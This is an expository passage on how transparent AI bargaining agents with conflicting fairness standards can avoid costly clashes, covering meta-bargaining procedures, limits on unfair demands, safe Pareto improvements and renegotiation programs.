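Designers already build different standards for dividing a surplus into their agents, sometimes without presenting them as views about fairness. Stastny and colleagues adapted a learning method that originally maximised the total payoff, which leads to plan A. Their version with a large enough penalty for inequality leads to plan B. Lin and colleagues' procedure tries pairs of programs and keeps the pair with the highest total payoff. This is harmless when both agents get the same payoff, but in an asymmetric game it amounts to the utilitarian solution, and the result depends on the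 units each company uses.

*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a hand-written bargaining agent that starts from Rubinstein's formula instead. With equally patient agents and very short rounds, that formula would give the Nash solution in the two-plan example, (6, 3). The designers then adjusted the agent for its likely opponents, many of which settle at exactly half, by adding a fallback for cases where the theory would give it less than 40%.

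The agent also offers more to people than to other AI agents, because people often reject lopsided offers, as they do in the ultimatum game. It offers at least 37% of the sum to an opponent it knows to be human, 26% to another AI agent and 32% if it can't tell.

If an opponent rejects an offer, the agent makes a higher one. This helps to save a deal with someone whose limits are unknown. But an opponent that could read the rule would also refuse acceptable offers, for as long as each increase was worth more than the delay.

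## What can transparent agents do when they disagree about the right division?

Suppose one company built agent 1 to use the Nash solution, so agent 1 proposes the lottery worth (6, 3). The other company built agent 2 to use the egalitarian solution, so agent 2 proposes plan B, worth (4, 4). Each agent can confirm from the other's code that the other is sincere. If neither gives way, both get 0.

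Norm-adaptive agents avoid such clashes by switching to a standard that both accept, but these two agents have no standard in common. They could bargain over which solution to use, or limit how much the other side gains from a demand they consider unfair. They could also arrange beforehand to replace a clash with an outcome better for both.

### Bargaining over solutions

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, turned the choice of a solution into a game of its own:

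1. Each agent names a bargaining solution.
2. Each agent demands the payoff that its own solution gives it.
3. The agents discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it has just demanded.
4. They apply the same two solutions to the outcomes that remain, and repeat from step 2.

The agents may name only solutions that are efficient, symmetric, scale-invariant and risk-sensitive (an agent does better when its opponent is more risk-averse). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both qualify. In the two-plan example, agent 1 prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives it 6.67, and agent 2 prefers the Nash solution, which gives it 3. They cannot both get these amounts, because 6.67 + 2 × 3 is more than 12.

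| Round | Agent 1's best remaining payoff | Agent 1's demand | Agent 2's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 6.32 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 6.15 | 3 |
| 4 | 6.15 | 6.08 | 3 |

Agent 2's demand never changes, because the Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and (6, 3) is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each agent's best available payoff, so every round of discarding lowers agent 1's next demand. Agent 1's demands approach (6, 3), so it gains nothing by naming its preferred rule.

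Van Damme proved that, of all the solutions the agents may name, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. If both agents name it, neither can gain by naming another. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not an equilibrium in the two-plan example. If both agents named it, agent 2 would get 2.67 but could get 3 by naming the Nash solution instead.

This doesn't help with the dispute between (6, 3) and (4, 4), because the egalitarian solution isn't scale-invariant, so agent 2 may not name it. If agent 2 were allowed to name it, the agents would be stuck. Agent 1 would demand 6, agent 2 would demand 4, and they would discard every division that gives either agent more than it demanded. Both (6, 3) and (4, 4) would remain. Since both rules satisfy independence, the agents would make the same demands in every later round.

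Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that the procedure can also waste part of the surplus. Suppose agent 1 names the Nash solution and agent 2 names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Their demands of 6 and 2.67 are compatible, but agent 2 could have had 3 without reducing agent 1's payoff. Naeve-Steinweg's modified procedure also supports the Nash solution and has other desirable properties. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) gives another procedure that supports the Nash solution, and it lets agents name any solution, so agent 2 could at least enter its own.

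Another approach builds on what the two proposals have in common. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, raise the disagreement point at each stage until it reaches the Pareto frontier. One way to do this is to guarantee each agent the lower of the two payoffs proposed for it. Both proposals give agent 1 at least 4 and agent 2 at least 3, so the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (4, 3). From there, the Nash solution is (5, 3.5) and the egalitarian solution is about (4.67, 3.67), so the disagreement point moves to (4.67, 3.5). Repeating this step moves it ever closer to (4.8, 3.6).

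That compromise rewards exaggeration. Suppose agent 1's company replaced the Nash solution with a version that gives agent 1 five-sixths of the weight. This version selects plan A, and the same process would then converge to (8, 2). Agent 2's company would have a similar reason to exaggerate if the frontier allowed it to ask for more than plan B.

A more basic objection to all these procedures is that somebody has to choose one. Agent 2's company has no reason to accept a procedure that it expects to favour agent 1's rule. It could instead propose the one in *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, which modifies a procedure of Chun's so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem. If agent 1's company proposes van Damme's procedure, the two companies now disagree about the procedure as well as the division, and a procedure for choosing between procedures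 would raise the same difficulty.

Bargaining at a higher level can still help if each level leaves less to argue about, as in repeated ROSE bargaining. It can also help if the companies choose a procedure before they know which games their agents will play, because neither company knows yet which side the procedure will favour. But an agent can refuse to take part at any level. An outside body could end the regress by imposing a procedure, but a body with that much authority could impose a division directly.

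### Limiting the gain from unfair demands

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) aims to let an agent reach some deal with another that sincerely disagrees about fairness, without giving other agents a reason to invent self-serving standards. It doesn't try to get the two sides to agree on one standard.

Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). Suppose player 2 insists on defecting once while player 1 always cooperates, which gives (9, 14). Player 1 would get more by accepting than the 8 it would get from mutual defection. But if it accepted, every player that could read its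 code would make the same demand.

Instead of refusing outright, player 1 can accept a deal worth (10, 11) if player 2 honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. Both get more than 8, but player 2 gets less than the 12 it could have had by accepting player 1's standard. In general, a player should accept less than its fair share only if the other player also gets less than its fair share.

In the two-plan example, agent 1 thinks that 3 is fair for agent 2, so it will accept less than 6 for itself as long as agent 2 gets less than 3. Agent 2 thinks that 4 is fair for agent 1, so it will accept less than 4 for itself as long as agent 1 gets less than 4. Both would therefore accept (3.9, 2.9). In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed the limiting case, in which each agent gets exactly what the other considers its fair share, which here is (4, 3).

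The agents can reach (4, 3) with a lottery that selects plan B with probability 13/18 and plan A with probability 1/9, and cancels the project with probability 1/6. The chance of cancelling penalizes each side's demand. It serves the same purpose as agent 2's policy of accepting plan A only 59% of the time, but here both agents apply the penalty at once, and neither has to know in advance what the other will ask for.

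*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a more formal version. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the agents choose an efficient point where these sets overlap. The sets always overlap if each agent has a response that leaves it unexploited whatever the others do, and these responses vary continuously with the others' behaviour. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to find an outcome where every agent is responding to the others in this way.

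The overlap can contain several efficient points, in which case *Cooperative Oracles* chooses one arbitrarily. This would happen in the two-plan example if the agents swapped standards, so that agent 1 accepted up to 4 for agent 2 and agent 2 accepted up to 6 for agent 1. Every point between (4, 4) and (6, 3) would then satisfy both agents, and they would still need a way to pick one.

### Why overclaiming doesn't pay

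Under Armstrong's rule, agent 1's payoff depends only on agent 2's standard. If agent 1's company claimed that plan A was fair, the result would be (4, 1), so agent 1 would still get 4 and only agent 2 would get less.

Commenters disagreed about whether this is good enough. One pointed out that agent 1 neither gains nor loses by overclaiming, so a little spite or noise could lead it to harm agent 2. It could also demand favours in return for not overclaiming. Yudkowsky's original rule avoids this because the other side's payoff shrinks with each step away from one's own standard.

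Suppose, for example, that each agent lowers the limit on the other's payoff by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls below what it considers fair. The table shows the results for this penalty and for a penalty of 0.5 if agent 2 keeps the egalitarian standard.

| What agent 1 claims is fair | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B (4, 4) | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
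| Nash solution (6, 3) | 4, 3 | 3.88, 2.79 | 2.67, 1.33 |
| Plan A (10, 1) | 4, 1 | 3.64, 0.36 | 0, 0 |

With any penalty, agent 1 loses by claiming more. But the penalty also makes both agents lose more when they honestly disagree. The commenter who raised the problem of spite therefore saw the penalty as a temporary aid, which agents could reduce towards zero as they came to understand each other's decision procedures. This is an argument for small penalties between transparent agents.

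An argument for larger penalties is that some agents accept anything. Suppose agent 1's company must fix its claim without knowing whether agent 2 limits unfair demands or gives in to them. Claiming plan A instead of (6, 3) gains 4 more from an agent that gives in. With no penalty, it loses nothing against the others, so even a tiny share of agents that give in makes overclaiming worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.1, overclaiming is worthwhile only if more than about 6% of agents give in, and with a penalty of 0.5, only if more than 40% do. Yudkowsky makes the same point more generally, arguing that the penalty has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't shift everybody's standard towards what those agents would accept.

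Agent 1's opportunities to deal with others can also weaken the penalty. Yudkowsky imagines a buyer who insists on an unfairly low price. A seller might respond by selling only half as many paperclips at that price, but the buyer can get the other half from another seller on the same terms. Agent 2 should therefore limit agent 1's total gain, including anything agent 1 could get by making the same demand of another partner.

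Even with no penalty, the agents lose more as their standards move apart. The last column below shows how much both payoffs could rise, in the same proportion, before reaching the frontier.

| Agent 1's standard | Agent 2's standard | Result | Possible increase for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 6, 2.67 | 6% |
| Nash | Egalitarian | 4, 3 | 20% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | 4, 2.67 | 29% |
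| Fair coin | Egalitarian | 4, 2.5 | 33% |
| Utilitarian | Egalitarian | 4, 1 | 100% |

Limits on unfair demands work only if the agents give up the surplus they fail to agree about. Armstrong noted that agents could offer to moderate their standards together, but negotiating again from the result to recover the loss can bring back the incentive to overclaim. If the agents applied the Nash solution to whatever the first round left over, they would move from (4, 3) to (5, 3.5). Had agent 1 claimed plan A, they would move from (4, 1) to (7, 2.5), so agent 1 would earn 2 more by exaggerating.

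Yudkowsky assumes a standard of fairness without arguing for it, since utilities have no common unit in which to split a gain evenly. An agent needs a view of what is fair before it can limit anything, and its designers need to believe the view is worth defending even at some loss.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on a division may still all prefer not to fight over it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to all players' strategies that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been under the original strategies, whatever those were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016.

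DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties could instead instruct their representatives to hold a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. Each side has the same chance of getting the territory, but neither suffers the damage of a war.

Another example is a surrogate goal. Suppose agent 1 again has its harmful button. Agent 2's company could design its agent to mind losing a worthless token very slightly more than it minds the real harm. Agent 1 would then do best to threaten the token. Agent 2 would concede about as much as before, but if the talks failed, its company would lose only the token.

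In both examples, the parties keep their original demands and only make disagreement less destructive. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, sees this as the main advantage of these approaches over bargaining solutions, because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair and neither has to weaken its position.

They do have to agree on which improvement to adopt. In the territorial dispute, one side might accept only a lottery based on the odds of war, while the other accepts only a fair coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. They also assumed that the parties assigned no probabilities to how their representatives would play, so it remained unclear whether a company with such beliefs would want to join.

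### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues address both difficulties for program games. They assume each company has beliefs about which program the other will submit and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. They call the result a subjective equilibrium. The beliefs may be wrong, so two companies can each act sensibly and still clash.

This happened to the two AI assistants scheduling a meeting in what DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Scheduling Game. The three slots give the assistants payoffs of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and both get 0 if they choose different slots. Each side can submit a stubborn program or a yielding one, which yields only to stubborn programs. Against a yielding program, a stubborn one gets 3 and another yielding one gets 0. Against a stubborn program, a stubborn one gets 0 and a yielding one gets 1. Each side should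 therefore submit the stubborn program if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other will submit the yielding one.

A renegotiation program adds a layer on top of such a program, which becomes its default:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up a replacement for that outcome in a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome another that is at least as good for both sides.
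4. If both programs name the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, act as the defaults would have.

In the Scheduling Game, both programs could switch to the third slot whenever their demands differ. Their default demands would still be the first and second slots, but the payoffs would be (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

A company may worry that agreeing to this weakens its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the layer never lowers the company's expected payoff if the company is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation, meaning that other programs treat a renegotiating program just as they would treat its default. The outcome changes only if both programs renegotiate and name the same replacement, and that replacement leaves neither side worse off.

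However, naming a single replacement brings back the selection problem. In the two-plan example, agent 1 might replace a clash with (6, 3) and agent 2 with (4, 4). The replacements don't match, so both agents still get 0.

### Sets of acceptable outcomes

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of replacements it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome from the overlap. It must pick one for which no other outcome in the overlap is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Otherwise, if the sets don't overlap, the programs revert to their defaults.

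A company can put its favourite outcome in its agent's set, along with every outcome that is worse for both sides. Suppose agent 1's set contains plan A and all outcomes that give agent 2 at most 1, while agent 2's set contains plan B and all outcomes that give agent 1 at most 4. The best outcome in both sets is (4, 1). If agent 2 had also accepted plan A, the agents would have chosen it. Agent 1's company therefore gives up nothing by adding the worse outcomes.

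DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither company has a reason to prefer a particular selection function, because whatever two programs can achieve under one, they can achieve under any other by adjusting their sets. For instance, if both shrink their sets to the same single outcome, every selection function picks that outcome. The companies do need to use the same function, much as they need to use the same programming language.

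An agent's set can also depend on the other agent's program. Suppose agent 1's company wants (4, 1) as a fallback and adds it to agent 1's set unconditionally. This raises agent 1's payoff from 0 to 4 against a program with which it would otherwise have clashed. But if the agents would otherwise have settled on (6, 0.8), the selection function might now pick (4, 1), since agent 2 prefers it. The company can avoid this by including (4, 1) only against programs that would otherwise leave agent 1 with less than 4.

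### The Pareto meet minimum

The payoff pair (4, 1) gives each agent its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. Agent 1's lowest is 4, at plan B, and agent 2's is 1, at plan A. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair the Pareto meet minimum, after earlier work by the economist Matthew Rabin. Each agent gets as much as it would by conceding completely, but the other agent doesn't get the benefit that such a concession would bring. In the Scheduling Game, the Pareto meet minimum is the third slot, (1, 1).

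Their main theorem is that if some agent gets less than this minimum in a subjective equilibrium, each company can extend its program's set in a particular way without lowering its expected payoff. If both do so, each agent gets at least its minimum, and the extended programs form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs.

The proof can be followed in the two-plan example, starting from a clash that pays (0, 0):

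1. Agent 1's company adds every outcome that gives agent 2 exactly 1 and agent 1 at least 4. On a graph, these form a line from (4, 1) to (10, 1).
2. If agent 2's program accepts none of these outcomes, the result stays the same. If it accepts some, the agents end up at one of them, and both do better than 0. So agent 1's company can't lose by adding the line.
3. In the same way, agent 2's company can add every outcome that gives agent 1 exactly 4 and agent 2 at least 1. These form a line from (4, 1) to (4, 4).
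4. The two lines meet at (4, 1). If both companies add them, the sets overlap and the agents get at least (4, 1).

If the agents had reached a poor agreement instead of clashing, the second step would also need the selection function to be transitive. A selection function is transitive if adding outcomes that are at least as good for both agents as the current choice never leads to a choice that is worse for either.

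The theorem rests on two assumptions about beliefs. The first is again that programs that don't renegotiate treat a renegotiating program just as they would treat its default. The second is that the other side won't become less accommodating in response to the added outcomes, and will at most add some of them to its own set. The argument for the second is that no outcome on the line from (4, 1) to (10, 1) gives agent 2 more than it would get by conceding plan A, so agent 2 has no reason to hold out for one.

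This defence wouldn't work if agent 1's company added more generous outcomes. Suppose agent 2's program would have accepted (8, 2), and agent 1's company adds (6, 3). Agent 2's company would then have a reason to remove (8, 2) from its own set, so agent 1 could end up worse off by being generous.

Agent 1's company is no worse off for adding its line but may be no better off, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that companies choose the larger set when the expected payoffs are equal. Their theorem shows that the companies weakly prefer these programs, not that every company must submit one.

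No stronger guarantee is possible under the same assumptions, even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and must improve both payoffs every time. Suppose agent 1's company expects agent 2's program to give up almost everything by the last round if agent 1 concedes a tiny amount. Agent 1's program then offers agent 2 only slightly more than 1, say (9.96, 1.02). If agent 2's company has similar beliefs, its program offers (4.02, 3.99). Each program's offer caps the other agent's payoff, so the agents end up at (4.02, 1.02). Both companies acted sensibly given their beliefs, and DiGiovanni and colleagues can bring the result as close to the minimum as they like by making the concessions small enough.

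Even so, the result improves on earlier work. Rabin had shown that players who talk before a game get at least these payoffs in equilibrium, but only if they know each other's strategies. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk point out that Yudkowsky's rule also guarantees the minimum when everybody follows it, but that he didn't prove each agent would want to follow it.

### Does a safer fallback encourage bigger demands?

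A company that expects a fallback may demand more. Without one, agent 1 should insist on plan A only if it thinks agent 2 is more than 40% likely to yield. With a guaranteed fallback of (4, 1), agent 1 gets at least 4 whether or not agent 2 yields, so it loses nothing by insisting. Agent 2 also loses nothing by insisting on plan B, because it gets at least 1, which is what plan A would give it. If fear of getting nothing would have led the two companies to settle on (6, 3), the fallback could leave both of them worse off.

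The fallback can also change what each standard of fairness recommends. If the agents measured their gains from (4, 1) instead of (0, 0), the Nash solution would move from (6, 3) to (7, 2.5), and the egalitarian solution would move from (4, 4) to (6, 3). Agent 2 would get less under both, so its company could reasonably refuse to join unless agent 1's program calculated its demands as if the fallback didn't exist.

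DiGiovanni discusses two conditions of this kind. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% when it expected no fallback.

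The difference matters for transparent agents because the code shows whether a program treats the two kinds of opponent alike, but not what the company would have written under other expectations. DiGiovanni considers participation independence enough in the theorem's setting, where companies submit their programs simultaneously, but leaves open whether agents should also require foreknowledge independence.

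The belief assumptions have weaknesses too. An opponent that refuses to renegotiate might check only whether a program renegotiates at all, treat renegotiation as a sign of softness and demand more. DiGiovanni also concedes that the published algorithm needs changing, because it offers the fallback to any opponent in the right format, however aggressively that opponent bargains.

Simultaneous submission may be less important. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument didn't seem to need it, though the details still need checking. If one company commits first, the other can respond, which may change what each gains by offering a fallback.

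Each agent must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different opponent. Otherwise, agent 1 can't tell whether agent 2 raised its demands because of the fallback. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises the parties can check only afterwards. In some cases, they find efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists. Other cases are NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

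Companies could rule out renegotiation by accident. A hasty commitment to plan B with no exceptions leaves no room for a fallback, and a blanket ban on an agent changing its goals would exclude surrogate goals. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably find these arrangements themselves, but that this isn't certain enough to rely on. As of April 2026, the models the Center on Long-Term Risk had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about these arrangements, even when given a lot of background material.

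### What each response secures

The responses differ in how much of the surplus they save and in how much the companies have to agree on first.

| Response | Result when Nash meets egalitarian | What the companies need |
|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's procedure | None, because agent 2 may not name its rule | The same procedure and the same list of permitted solutions |
| Raising the disagreement point | 4.8, 3.6 | The same procedure, and standards that neither side exaggerates |
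| Limiting unfair demands | About 4, 3 | A way to scale back a deal, and a standard of fairness for each agent |
| Renegotiation with the minimal sets | At least 4, 1 | The same program format and selection function, and a belief that nobody will punish renegotiation |

Only the disagreement-point procedure reaches the frontier in this dispute, but it is also the easiest to exploit. With limits on unfair demands, the agents lose a sixth of what they could have had, but agent 1's company can't raise its payoff against agent 2's limit by changing its claim. The guarantee of (4, 1) saves less of the surplus, but it holds even if each company cares only about its own payoff and has no view about fairness.

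The companies can combine limits with renegotiation. Agent 1's set could contain every outcome that gives agent 2 at most 3, and agent 2's set every outcome that gives agent 1 at most 4. The overlap then includes (4, 3), the best outcome in it for both agents, so every selection function picks it. The theorem gives agent 1's company no reason to offer agent 2 more than 1, and doing so may lose it some chances of a better deal. It offers up to 3 because it considers 3 to be agent 2's fair share.
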